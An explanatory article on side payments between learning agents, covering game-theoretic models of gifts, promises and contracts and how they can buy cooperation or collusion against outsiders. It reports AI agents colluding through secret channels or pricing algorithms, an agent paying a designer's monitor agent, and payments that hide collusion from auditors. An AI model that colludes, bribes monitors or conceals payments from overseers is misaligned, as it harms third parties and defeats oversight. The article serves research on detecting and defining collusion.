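# Side payments between learning agents and collusion against third parties

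## Learning agents and the ways they can pay each other

A learning agent is a program that adjusts its choices based on the rewards it receives, acting for a user or for the designer who set up the system. A side payment is a transfer of reward or money from one such agent to another that the rules of their main task do not prescribe. Learning agents already do much of the bidding in online advertising auctions. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos note in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) that these agents may go through thousands or even millions of auctions an hour.

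Learning agents that each pursue their own reward often do worse than they could, and most research on side payments treats the payments as a remedy. But a payment can also buy cooperation that harms an outsider, meaning anyone affected by the agents' conduct who is not a party to the payment. Both uses rely on the same few ideas from game theory and machine learning.

### Games, rewards and regret

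A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which several players each choose an action and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. Two shops that set prices on the same street are playing a game. A learning agent receives its payoff as a reward, a number that its learning rule is designed to maximize over time. In Harvest, a simulated orchard used in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020), an agent receives a reward of 1 for every apple it eats. Such agents are usually trained with reinforcement learning, in which they start out acting more or less at random and shift towards actions that have brought reward.

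A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In Stag Hunt, for example, two people each choose between hunting a stag and gathering mushrooms. If both hunt, each gets 2. Gathering yields 1 whatever the other does. Hunting alone ends in injury, which *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) sets at −2 in its mildest version of the game. Both hunting is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to mushrooms drops from 2 to 1. Both gathering is also an equilibrium, because a gatherer who switches to hunting alone gets hurt. So a game can have both a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the definition gives no reason to expect the good one.

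Theorists who study payments usually prefer not to tie their results to one learning algorithm. They assume only that the agents have no regret in the long run. Take a commuter who chooses every morning between a bridge and a tunnel. After a hundred days the trips have averaged 40 minutes, and the traffic records show that the bridge every day would have averaged 35. The commuter's regret is five minutes a day. In the notation of Kolumbus and colleagues, the regret of agent *i* over *T* rounds is

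$$\text{Regret}_i = \max_{s}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(s, s_{-i}^{t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(s_i^{t}, s_{-i}^{t}),$$

where $u_i$ is the agent's payoff, $s_i^t$ the action it took in round *t*, and $s_{-i}^t$ what everyone else did in that round. A no-regret learner is one whose total regret grows more slowly than *T*, so that in the long run it does at least as well per round as the best single action would have done. The comparison holds the others' past actions fixed. It leaves out how they might have responded had the agent behaved differently, and that omission matters a good deal for cooperation.

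### Why independent learners stop cooperating

A social dilemma is a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but the group does better if nobody is selfish. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
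| Row player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it gives a player the higher payoff whatever the other does, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It also gives the pair their lowest total payoff, 2, compared with 4 if both cooperate.

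The structure stays the same with more players. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) give the example of villagers who share a forest. Whoever fells an extra tree keeps the profit, while the whole village bears the damage from overcutting. In their strict definition, cooperating always raises the group's total payoff, defecting always gives the individual a higher payoff, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.

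No-regret learners drift into defection in the table above because defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating in every round. An agent's average regret therefore equals the share of rounds in which it cooperated, and can approach zero only if that share does. Kolumbus and colleagues prove more generally that no-regret learners always converge to the unique equilibrium in any game where one player has a dominant action, a second player has one once the first player's choice is settled, and so on for the remaining players. People who meet repeatedly can hold each other to cooperation by threatening to retaliate, but an agent that judges its past choices against a fixed record of the other side's moves does not take such threats into account.

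For reinforcement learning algorithms without a no-regret guarantee, the evidence that they learn to play selfishly is experimental. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, consider that evidence strong and say that reinforcement learning reliably finds the selfish equilibrium in social dilemmas, though nobody has proved that it must. Language models also defect, without learning during the game. Tewolde and colleagues tested six recent models, large and small, with and without step-by-step reasoning, in four one-shot dilemmas, and all of them defected throughout.

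### Gifts, promises and contracts

The simplest way for one agent to pay another is a gift. Lupu and Precup gave their ten orchard agents an extra action, firing a beam that splits a reward of 1 among the agents in range. In the version that counts as a side payment, the giver loses the same amount. The giver alone decides when to give, and nobody owes anything afterwards, so there is nothing to enforce. Actions were private and all agents looked alike, so a recipient saw its reward go up without learning who had paid or for what.

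Gifts of this sort tend to die out. If a player in the table above defects and hands over 1, the other player receives it whether it cooperates or defects. The gift therefore leaves the other player's best choice unchanged and makes the giver poorer. Wang and colleagues prove that in a game played once, where players choose gift and action together, a player always does better by giving nothing, and the option to give creates no new equilibrium in non-random actions. They add that repeated play can be different, since one agent may learn to make its behaviour depend on receiving a gift. In the orchard, gifting fell towards zero during training.

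Even so, gifts can change where learning ends up. Early gifts in Stag Hunt make hunting alone less risky, and more pairs of learners then settle on hunting the stag. The orchard agents that paid for their own gifts were also the only group to avoid a collapse of the apple stock, though partly because they used a second beam to knock neighbours out of the game for a while, which kept the number of harvesters down to what the orchard could sustain. Lupu and Precup think these agents learned to do this early because training forces agents to try actions at random, including gifts, and an agent loses no reward on a random gift when nobody is in range.

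A promise makes the transfer depend on what the other agent does. Suppose the row player promises to pay 1.1 only if the column player cooperates. Against a cooperator, the column player now gets 3.1 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is its dominant action. The row player still prefers to defect, which gives it 3 − 1.1 = 1.9 and the column player 1.1. Both get more than the 1 they would each get from mutual defection, but their total of 3 is one less than they would get from mutual cooperation.

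Here the payer decides alone. In the model of Kolumbus and colleagues, the payer's user writes the promise into the agent as a payment policy (a rule stating how much it pays for each possible outcome of a round) and leaves it in place long enough for the other side to learn. No third party guarantees the promise. The payer has to observe the other agent's action, but the recipient need not know that a promise exists, since its learning algorithm will learn that one action now pays better. The recipient does not have to agree either. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) states that recipients in its system cannot reject an incentive.

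Working out what to promise is hard. Yang and colleagues built a game called Escape Room, in which an agent gets a reward of 10 for walking through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1. Ordinary learners never solved it. When they could also give reward to each other as an extra action, they solved it in some runs and failed in others. Paying is hard to learn because a payment reduces the giver's reward at once, while the recipient changes its behaviour only after many learning updates, usually in later episodes. The agents that Yang and colleagues designed avoid this problem by calculating how a payment will shift the recipient's next update, and they came close to the best possible total reward. When one of them played the prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, the payer defected and the paid agent cooperated, as in the worked example above.

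A contract needs consent, and something other than the payer enforces it. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose a rule for transferring reward, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the environment itself changes the rewards from then on. An agent may still choose any action it likes, but it cannot escape the transfer, so there is no such thing as breach. All parties see the terms before they act. Their example is a contract under which a defector pays 1.5 to the other player (if both defect, the payments cancel). Applied to the payoffs above, it produces this game:

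| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Row player defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now the dominant strategy for both players. Each also gains by signing, because refusing returns them to the old game and a payoff of 1, while accepting gives them 2. Contracts between reinforcement learning agents can also fix actions instead of transfers. In the system of Hughes and colleagues, two agents that submit identical offers become bound, and the environment blocks every action except the promised one. In a looser variant, the agent has six time steps to take the promised action and loses 1 if it doesn't. Every agent sees the offers from the previous step. Outside a simulation, something other than the environment has to enforce the contract, and Willis and colleagues list courts, self-executing code on a blockchain,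 and programs that can inspect one another before they act.

### A cure for dilemmas

Researchers introduced these channels because the obvious alternative, rewriting every agent's reward to include the group's welfare, requires control over all the agents, which nobody has when they belong to different owners. With payments, each agent can still pursue only its own reward. Tewolde and colleagues credit the idea to the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 work on people whose activities harm their neighbours. In reinforcement learning, gifting and learned incentives both date from 2020. Reward exchange followed in 2023, when Willis and colleagues proposed that agents commit in advance to keep a fraction of all their future reward and divide the rest among the others. By their formula, the dilemma in the first table disappears once each player keeps less than two thirds of its reward. In *Dynamic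 Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), Altmann, Phan and colleagues have agents exchange the differences between their rewards, so that nobody has to retune the size of the payments when the game's rewards change.

These studies mostly measure success by the total or average reward of the agents in the game, which leaves out effects on anyone outside it. Suppose the villagers sell their timber in a nearby town. A contract under which they all fell fewer trees may save the forest, but it may also raise the price the town pays. A contract can also harm an agent in the game who is not party to it. Hughes and colleagues trained three agents on a game with a single prize, which the three split equally when none of them could make binding deals. When two of them could sign contracts and the third could not, the two learned to share the whole prize and left the third with nothing.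 The contract worked as designed, and measured by the pair's rewards alone, the result counts as cooperation.

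## When cooperation between agents is collusion, and what a payment adds

Collusion is joint conduct that, compared with a stated baseline, benefits some agents at the expense of an outsider or the designer. In the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, two agents made contracts that shut out a third, which fits this definition. The baseline is easy to pick there because the experimenters also ran the game without contracts. In other cases, someone has to choose the baseline, and that choice often determines whether the conduct counts as collusion.

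### Definitions and their baselines

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the broadest definition of AI collusion, which is any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This definition doesn't specify who must find the cooperation unwanted. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) proposed a formal definition for learning agents. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), Foxabbott and colleagues started from three features that people usually associate with collusion: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the colluders at someone else's expense. They kept only the last. Victims lose whether or not the colluders hide what they do, and it is doubtful that a learning algorithm intends anything.

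The definition compares two joint policies. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and a joint policy lists one for every agent. Write $U^k(\pi)$ for the total reward that agent *k* can expect under the joint policy $\pi$, with later rewards discounted. Then $\pi'$ is weakly collusive relative to $\pi$ if

$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi) \text{ for every colluder } j, \qquad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi) \text{ for every victim } i.$$

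Collusion requires at least two colluders and at least one victim, and no agent can be both. The baseline $\pi$ can be any joint policy. Strong collusion also requires that $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both be Nash equilibria, so that no agent would abandon either of them on its own.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) applied the weak definition to language models playing Liar's Bar, a four-player bluffing card game. They compared games in which two players shared a secret message channel with games in which no one did. With the channel, the two allies' average reward per game rose from 10.33 to 31.80, while the other two players' average fell from 3.89 to 3.06. The allies largely stopped challenging suspected bluffs, with their challenge rate dropping from 98% to 31%. Zeng and Rudzicz did not test for strong collusion, because language models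 need not play equilibrium strategies. The allies gained far more than the others lost, so weakly collusive conduct can raise the players' total reward.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, fix the baseline in advance. Their agents play the same game over and over, and the comparison is with what would happen if they played the Nash equilibrium of a single round every time. Conduct is collusive only if

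$$W(Q^0) < W(Q^{\text{Nash}}),$$

where $Q^0$ is the sequence of actions the agents actually follow, $Q^{\text{Nash}}$ is the equilibrium sequence, and *W* adds up the outsider's welfare over all rounds, again discounting later ones. There is a further condition, that the threat of retaliation keeps the agents in line. Harm that agents do without any such threat therefore falls outside the definition. The baseline also has a practical drawback, which Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge: in general, nobody knows an efficient way to compute a Nash equilibrium.

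Rose and colleagues object to the requirement that colluders gain. Language models may have no coherent preferences, so it can be unclear what would count as a gain. They cite the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which did not obviously benefit the OpenAI agents involved. It mattered because of the harm, as the two companies judged it. They define collusion as two or more agents communicating with each other and then each taking an action that the platform's operator classes as harmful. Watching another agent's past actions counts as communication. A stricter version also requires that the communication caused the harmful actions, but checking that means rerunning events with the messages removed, which is often impossible.

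The objection is a good one for language models, but it is weaker for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because somebody wrote down their rewards and anyone with access can add them up. Even if we drop the gain, we still need a baseline, and the operator has to choose it by saying which actions are acceptable.

### Hard cases

Ordinary competition can count as weakly collusive, depending on the baseline. In *Utah Pie v. Continental Baking*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1967, a local company had started making frozen pies in Salt Lake City, and national brands cut their prices there. If the cuts won back customers, each brand did better and the newcomer did worse than if the brands had kept their old prices. Relative to that baseline, the cuts were weakly collusive, even if no brand considered the others. Another possible baseline is the equilibrium after the newcomer's arrival,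 where every firm sets its best price given everyone else's. That baseline already includes the price cuts, so the newcomer has lost nothing relative to it. The cuts don't meet the strong definition either, because the old prices stopped being an equilibrium once the newcomer arrived.

Whether cooperation counts as collusion also depends on whose losses matter. Pie buyers paid less, but according to *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022), the court's majority found that the brands had broken antitrust law, while the dissent thought the ruling itself would weaken competition. Legal thinking later moved towards the view that antitrust law exists to protect consumers, not competitors.

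The prisoner's dilemma can describe a price cartel between two sellers, with a high price as cooperation and a low price as defection. When both charge high prices, each earns 2 instead of 1, at their customers' expense. High prices are weakly collusive relative to low prices, but they are not strongly collusive if the sellers meet only once, since each could earn 3 by undercutting the other.

Suppose instead that the sellers meet repeatedly, and that each responds to undercutting by charging low prices forever. A seller that undercuts then gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round. If each round counts for $\delta$ times as much as the previous one, the later losses add up to $\delta/(1-\delta)$, which is at least 1 when $\delta$ is at least one half. Sellers who care that much about the future have no reason to undercut, so high prices are now an equilibrium, and the cartel meets both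 the strong definition and Sivachandran and Paleja's definition.

A badly chosen baseline can still hide the harm. If the baseline is last year's prices, a cartel that has run for ten years appears to harm nobody, because last year's prices were already the cartel's. The Nash baseline can also fail. Chassang and Ortner cite the economist Peter Diamond's result that if shopping around takes customers time or money, a single round may have an equilibrium in which all firms charge the monopoly price, however many firms there are. A cartel charging that price would leave customers no worse off than in the equilibrium, so this baseline would show no harm. American courts mostly avoid the comparison in cases of explicit price-fixing. In 1899 the Supreme Court condemned a bid-rigging cartel even though its members claimed that their prices were reasonable.

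A strike has much the same structure as a cartel. Workers who would each accept a low wage on their own refuse it together, and the employer ends up paying more. If the baseline is each worker bargaining alone, the strike is weakly collusive, because the workers gain and the employer loses, provided the higher wage eventually makes up for the pay lost while striking. But if the employers had agreed among themselves to hold wages down, one could instead take as the baseline the wage they would pay if they competed for workers. A strike that only restores this wage takes nothing from them. Chassang and Ortner mention a parallel case, in which buyers who band together against a cartel of sellers can raise overall welfare. US law has exempted unions from antitrust law since the Clayton Act of 1914.

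When agents break a designer's bad rule, the relevant baseline for judging collusion is the designer's own objective. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call a group of two or more agents Δ-collusive if its actions push that objective at least Δ below its best value. In practice, they compare against the same system's result when nobody colludes. The group need not gain anything. Suppose a designer scores hospital agents on admitting patients in order of arrival, and two agents agree to let a dying patient go first. The score falls, so by this measure they have colluded. If the designer had scored lives saved, the same swap would have raised the score. Nakamura and colleagues let an auditor substitute a different objective, but that only helps if somebody notices that the written one is wrong.

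Harm without intent or secrecy is probably the most common case among pricing programs. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and a study summarized in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Compared with margins before adoption, the stations gained and drivers lost, which is enough for weak collusion. An investigator whose baseline was a later year, when the algorithms were already in place, would have found no change. The baseline hardly matters here under the definition in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which requires the agents to coordinate secretly and to depart from the designer's intended rules. Programs that openly post high prices, as their owners hoped, do neither. Drivers pay the same whether or not the programs coordinate secretly, which seems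 a reason to leave secrecy out of the definition.

### What a payment adds

None of these definitions involves payment, but payment changes which joint actions agents will agree to. Suppose agents A and B can act together so that A gains 5, B loses 2 and an outsider, C, loses 10. If either A or B declines, all three get 0, which is the baseline.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
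| Joint action without payment | 5 | −2 | −10 | −7 |
| Joint action, and A pays B 3 | 2 | 1 | −10 | −7 |

Without a payment, B refuses because it would lose 2. If A pays B an amount *t*, A ends up with 5 − *t* and B with *t* − 2, so both gain for any *t* between 2 and 5. The payment only moves reward from A to B, so the total falls by 7 whatever the size of the payment.

The general rule is that without transfers every colluder must gain from the joint action, and with transfers only their sum must. In symbols, the condition for a group *K* of colluders changes from

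$$U^j(\pi') - U^j(\pi) > 0 \text{ for every } j \text{ in } K \qquad \text{to} \qquad \sum_{j \in K} \left[ U^j(\pi') - U^j(\pi) \right] > 0,$$

with *U* counting only the rewards of the main game. The proof takes two steps. If the sum is positive, the members who gain can cover the losses of the others and divide what remains, so that everyone comes out ahead. If the sum is zero or negative, no payments within the group can make everyone better off, because whatever one member receives another has paid. In the example the sum is 5 − 2 = 3. C's loss does not appear in the condition at all, and A and B would strike the same deal if it were 1,000. They would also strike it if C gained 10, which is why the same payments can cure a social dilemma.

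The rule assumes that the whole payment reaches B. If B receives only a fraction *k* of what A gives up, the most A can usefully offer is worth 5*k* to B, so the deal works only if *k* is above 0.4. The rule also assumes a promise B believes or an enforced contract, since a gift would not bind B.

Agents that meet repeatedly can sometimes do without side payments by taking turns. If A and B swap roles every round, each alternates between 5 and −2, averaging 1.5 per round, so both benefit from the joint action. They can only do this if their roles are interchangeable, which they are not when one agent's job is to check the other.

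Payment also makes collusion harder to recognize. An auditor who sees the rewards of the main game but not the payment will find that B lost 2 and conclude that A and B were not even weakly collusive. With the payment included, they were at least weakly collusive. Under Sivachandran and Paleja's definition, the deal would not count as collusion even if the auditor saw everything, because A and B can make it once, with no threat of retaliation. Their definition suits sellers who hold each other to a high price, but it fits poorly when one agent simply pays another to collude.

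### When the outsider can pay too

C has more at stake than A. A can offer B at most just under 5, which would leave B with just under 3 after its own loss. If C offers B 4 to refuse, B does better by refusing. B then has 4, C has lost 4 instead of 10, A has 0, and the total is back at 0. This is the same rule applied to all three agents. Their payoffs under the joint action sum to −7, so once everyone can pay, somebody can always afford to stop it. Coase's work leads to the same conclusion.

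That outcome requires more than a way to make payments. C also has to know about the plan in time, find B, and be able to check that B refused. If C stands for ten thousand customers who each lose a thousandth of a unit, none of them has a reason to pay on behalf of the rest.

The remedy also gives agents a reason to look for harmful actions they can be paid to refuse. Suppose A stood to gain only 1. The sum for A and B would be −1, so no payment between them could make the joint action worthwhile, and C would be safe. But if C cannot see what A stands to gain, B can pretend to have a good offer from A and charge C for turning it down. What C will pay depends on its own loss, not on the gain to A and B, so agents would earn the most by offering to refuse whatever hurts C most. The harmful action is still available after C pays, so B can ask for payment again in the next round.

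Whether C gained or lost depends on the baseline. Compared with the joint action, C has saved 6. Compared with nobody having proposed it, C is 4 poorer and B is 4 richer. If B gives A a share of the money, A and B are weakly collusive against C even though they never carried out the action.

### Bribes, threats and tacit collusion

A side payment is a bribe when it buys conduct against someone the recipient is supposed to serve. A's payment of 3 to B is a bribe if B is C's purchasing agent, or a monitor that the designer employs to protect C. If B is an independent business that owes C nothing, the same payment is the price of B's help. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but a designer who sets B's rewards can use them to influence the deal, and C has no such means when B is an independent business.

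A could also get B's help by threatening it. Suppose A can impose a loss of 3 on B for refusing. B then loses 2 by joining in and 3 by refusing, so it joins in, and A keeps the whole 5. A must pay a bribe every time it works, but loses nothing by making a threat unless B defies it. However, A may lose something by punishing B, and in a single encounter it has nothing to gain from punishment once B has refused, so B may doubt the threat. With a payment, B doesn't have to believe that A would harm it, though A does have to keep its promise to pay.

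The definitions treat a threatened agent differently from a bribed one. B has lost 2 relative to the original baseline of 0, so it is a victim like C, and there is no collusion because only A has gained. If the baseline is instead the outcome in which A carries out its threat, B has gained 1 and counts as a colluder. The original baseline seems better, because otherwise A could turn its victims into colluders by threatening them with something worse.

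In tacit collusion the agents neither pay nor talk to one another. Each has learned that departing from a profitable pattern brings retaliation. No-regret learners cannot learn this in the usual analysis, but Q-learning agents can. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. If the situation includes the last few rounds, an agent can learn to respond to what the other just did. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that such agents can learn to cooperate when they train against copies of themselves. This cooperation would be welcome among villagers who share a forest, but between two sellers it is a cartel. For richer pricing games the evidence comes from simulations, so Sivachandran and Paleja assume learned retaliation there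 rather than prove it.

Tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high merely by watching each other, is hard to prosecute. Chassang and Ortner explain that economists define collusion by conduct, whereas American courts look for an agreement, and in practice for evidence that the firms communicated. Part of the difficulty is the remedy, because a judge cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react when it sets prices.

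Tacit collusion has a limit that paid collusion lacks. The retaliation that sustains it is often a return to competition, which deters only agents that do better by colluding than they would by competing. B loses 2 in every round of the joint action and would get 0 if the arrangement broke down, so this threat does not deter it. A needs either a harsher threat or a payment to keep B involved.

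## Paying another agent to change what it learns

If B is a learning program, A can only change the rewards B learns from, not make it an offer and wait for an answer. Kolumbus and colleagues worked out what this costs and when it is worth it, in a model they published in 2024 and have since revised.

### The payment-policy game

The model separates the agents from the users who own them. The agents are no-regret learners, and the users care only about their long-run average payoff. The users move first, and only once. Each gives its agent a payment policy, which fixes for every joint action $s$ the amount $p_{ij}(s)$ that agent *i* hands to agent *j* in any round that ends in $s$. Payments cannot be negative or exceed some large cap *M*. The agents then play the same game for *T* rounds. In round *t*, agent *i* receives

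$$v_i^t = u_i(s^t) + \sum_{j \neq i} \left( p_{ji}(s^t) - p_{ij}(s^t) \right),$$

where $u_i(s^t)$ is its payoff from the game itself, and the sum adds what the others pay it and subtracts what it pays them. The agent learns from $v_i^t$ as a whole.

A game is stable, in their terms, if no user would gain by being the first to introduce payments. The prisoner's dilemma they start with is not stable. It is a lopsided version in which the row player gains more from defecting against a cooperator than the column player does:

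| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| Row defects | 2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Without payments both agents learn to defect, and each user gets 1/3. Now suppose the row user promises $1/3 + \varepsilon$ whenever the column agent cooperates, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The agents then learn from these rewards:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
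|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1/3 − ε, 1 + ε | 0, 1 |
| Row defects | 5/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε | 1/3, 1/3 |

Cooperating now earns the column agent ε more than defecting, whatever the row agent does. The row agent still does better by defecting. So the agents settle in the bottom left cell, where the row user gets about 5/3 and the column user about 1/3. The total triples from 2/3 to 2, and the row user keeps nearly all of the increase. A person in the column player's position might have held out for a bigger share, but a no-regret learner moves to whichever action earns slightly more.

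The column user could likewise try to pay the row agent to cooperate. To prevent this, the row user adds a second rule to the policy, which makes its own agent pay the maximum, *M*, if it ever cooperates. No offer the column user can afford will then make cooperation attractive to the row agent, which stops incurring the penalty once it has learned to defect. With both rules in place, neither user can gain more than ε by changing policy. A second equilibrium of this kind exists with the roles reversed, but it gives the two users a total of only 1, because the column player earns just 1 by defecting against a cooperator.

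### What an outcome costs

The general price formula builds on *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011), which considers a party that wants to influence a game but can only promise payments for particular outcomes. It cannot change the rules, forbid any action or fine anyone. In the paper's example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast one to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself, and sharing halves the payoff. The party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and promises agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other agent does, agent 1 now does better with the fast provider and agent 2 with the slow one. They therefore choose different providers, and the party pays nothing because it promised payments only if they chose the same one.

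The lowest price for securing a given outcome *y* is

$$k(y) = \sum_j \left[ u_j^{BR}(y) - u_j(y) \right].$$

Here $u_j(y)$ is player *j*'s payoff in *y*, and $u_j^{BR}(y)$ is the most *j* could get by changing only its own action while everyone else sticks to *y*. The bracket is therefore the most *j* could gain by deviating from *y*. If *y* is an equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating, so the price is zero.

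The payer in the model of Kolumbus and colleagues is one of the players and uses its own money. It doesn't need to reward its own agent for playing *y*, since it can instead make the agent hand a large sum to the others whenever it does anything else. The payer's own temptation therefore drops out of the price, and the cost per round to player *i* is

$$\text{cost}_i(y) = k(y) - R_i(y, y) + o(1), \qquad \text{where } R_i(x, y) = u_i^{BR}(y) - u_i(x).$$

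Kolumbus and colleagues call $R_i(x,y)$ comparative regret. It is the difference between the highest payoff *i* could get if the others played *y* and the payoff *i* gets when everyone plays *x*. $R_i(y,y)$ is therefore the most *i* could gain by deviating from *y* while the others stay. The *o*(1) term covers payments that agents trigger while they are still learning, whose per-round average shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

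Let *x* be how the agents play without payments, and let *w* be the total payoff of all players. Player *i* profits from inducing *y* if $u_i(y) - \text{cost}_i(y) > u_i(x)$. Leaving out the learning costs, the cost is the sum of the other players' temptations, so the left side equals

$$u_i(y) - \sum_{j \neq i} \left[ u_j^{BR}(y) - u_j(y) \right] = w(y) - \sum_{j \neq i} u_j^{BR}(y).$$

The right side equals $w(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} u_j(x)$. Rearranging gives the condition

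$$w(y) - w(x) > \sum_{j \neq i} R_j(x, y).$$

A payment is profitable only if it raises the total payoff by more than the sum of the others' comparative regrets, and the payer's profit is the difference. In the prisoner's dilemma above, moving from mutual defection to the bottom left cell raises the total by 4/3. The column player's comparative regret is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the row user gains 4/3. Moving to mutual cooperation would raise the total by 2/3, but the column player's comparative regret would be 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, so the row user would make no profit. A row user who knows the payoffs will therefore pay for the lopsided outcome in the bottom left cell rather than the fair outcome of mutual cooperation.

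If *y* is an equilibrium with a higher total payoff than *x*, some user always gains by inducing it, because at least one user's payoff must rise and the price is zero apart from learning costs. In Stag Hunt, for example, a user could promise its partner 3.1 whenever the partner hunts alone. Hunting alone then yields −2 + 3.1 = 1.1, compared with 1 for gathering, so the partner's agent learns to hunt whatever the payer's agent does. The payer's agent then learns to hunt too, and the payments stop. Early gifts in this game only made it more likely that both agents would hunt, but with no-regret learners the promise guarantees it.

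The same reasoning applies to a collusive equilibrium. If high prices are one of several equilibria of a pricing game, a seller may need to pay only while the agents are learning. An auditor who checked the accounts a year later would find high prices and no payments.

### The outsider's loss cancels

In the example of A, B and C, a joint action gives A 5, costs B 2 and costs C 10, and everyone gets 0 if A or B declines. Let *y* be the joint action and *x* the outcome in which nothing happens. If A joins, B gains 2 by declining, since it gets 0 instead of −2. A gains nothing by declining if B joins. So $k(y) = 2$ and $R_A(y,y) = 0$, the cost to A is 2, and A keeps 3, less the small ε that makes B learn to join.

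C makes no choices in this game and only loses, so we can add it as a player with one action. The best payoff it can get against *y* is then its payoff in *y*, −10, and its comparative regret is −10 − 0 = −10.

| Players counted | Change in total payoff | Others' comparative regret | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A, B and C, who loses 10 | 5 − 2 − 10 = −7 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 3 |
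| A, B and C, who loses 1,000 | 5 − 2 − 1,000 = −997 | 0 − 1,000 = −1,000 | 3 |

C's loss appears on both sides of the condition, so it cancels. The same happens with any player whose part in *y* is already its best response, whether *y* helps or harms that player. The payer only has to compensate players who would otherwise do something else, and C would play its part in *y* without payment.

Some user gains by moving the agents to the best equilibrium, but a user may gain more by moving them to a worse outcome. In this example, the best outcome with C included is that nothing happens. The agents reach it without any payments, but A gains 3 by paying them to leave it.

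### Why two players are safe and three are not

In a two-player game, no equilibrium with payments leaves either user worse off than it would be without them. Kolumbus and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If one user were worse off, it could switch to a policy that returns whatever payment it receives in each outcome and offers nothing more. Both agents would then learn from the rewards of the original game, and that user would get the payoff it had without payments. It would gain by switching, so the original policies could not have been an equilibrium.

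The result covers only equilibria, so a user who has not responded to a payment policy can still lose. Suppose an established shop can charge its normal price or start a price war, and a newcomer can stay or leave (the shop's payoff comes first):

| | Newcomer stays | Newcomer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Normal price | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Price war | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The normal price is better for the shop whatever the newcomer does, so the agents settle on an outcome that gives them 2 each. Suppose the shop's user now adopts a policy that its agent must pay the newcomer a huge sum whenever the shop charges the normal price. The shop's agent learns to wage the price war, and the newcomer's agent learns to leave. The shop gets 3, the newcomer gets 1, and the shop hardly ever has to pay the huge sum. The newcomer's user can undo this by promising to return the money, but must notice the policy first.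 Kolumbus and colleagues show that payments are tempting for this reason in any finite two-player game where no-regret agents can settle on only one outcome, but where the result would depend on which player committed first.

The proof fails with a third player. A player can cancel a payment it receives by returning the money, but A's payment goes to B. C can't take that money from B and give it back to A, because a payment policy can only give away C's own money. If C has none, then A paying B just over 2, with nobody else paying anything, is an equilibrium up to ε, and C loses 10 in every round. If C has money, it can try to outbid A, but unlike returning a payment, this costs C money.

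### Players who reason instead of learning

Economists had already studied side payments between fully rational players. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, let players commit, before a game, to payments that depend on which actions the players then choose. Everyone knows all the payoffs, and making a contract costs nothing. Jackson and Wilkie found that the players do not always reach the outcome with the highest total payoff, although Coase's work suggests that they would under these conditions. Their examples include firms competing in the same market, people contributing to a public good, and users of a commons.

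This can go wrong, as in the second equilibrium of the lopsided prisoner's dilemma, where the column user commits its own agent to defecting by making it pay *M* if it cooperates. The two users get a total of 1 instead of the 2 they could have had, and the row user cannot afford any offer that would fix this. The timing of offers also matters. *Alternate contracts for side payments*, a later reply to Jackson and Wilkie, finds that more equilibria of a certain efficient type remain when two players take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously.

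Outsiders can benefit from such inefficiency. If the players are two sellers, they earn the most in total by charging the monopoly price, and buyers are better off if the sellers fail to do so.

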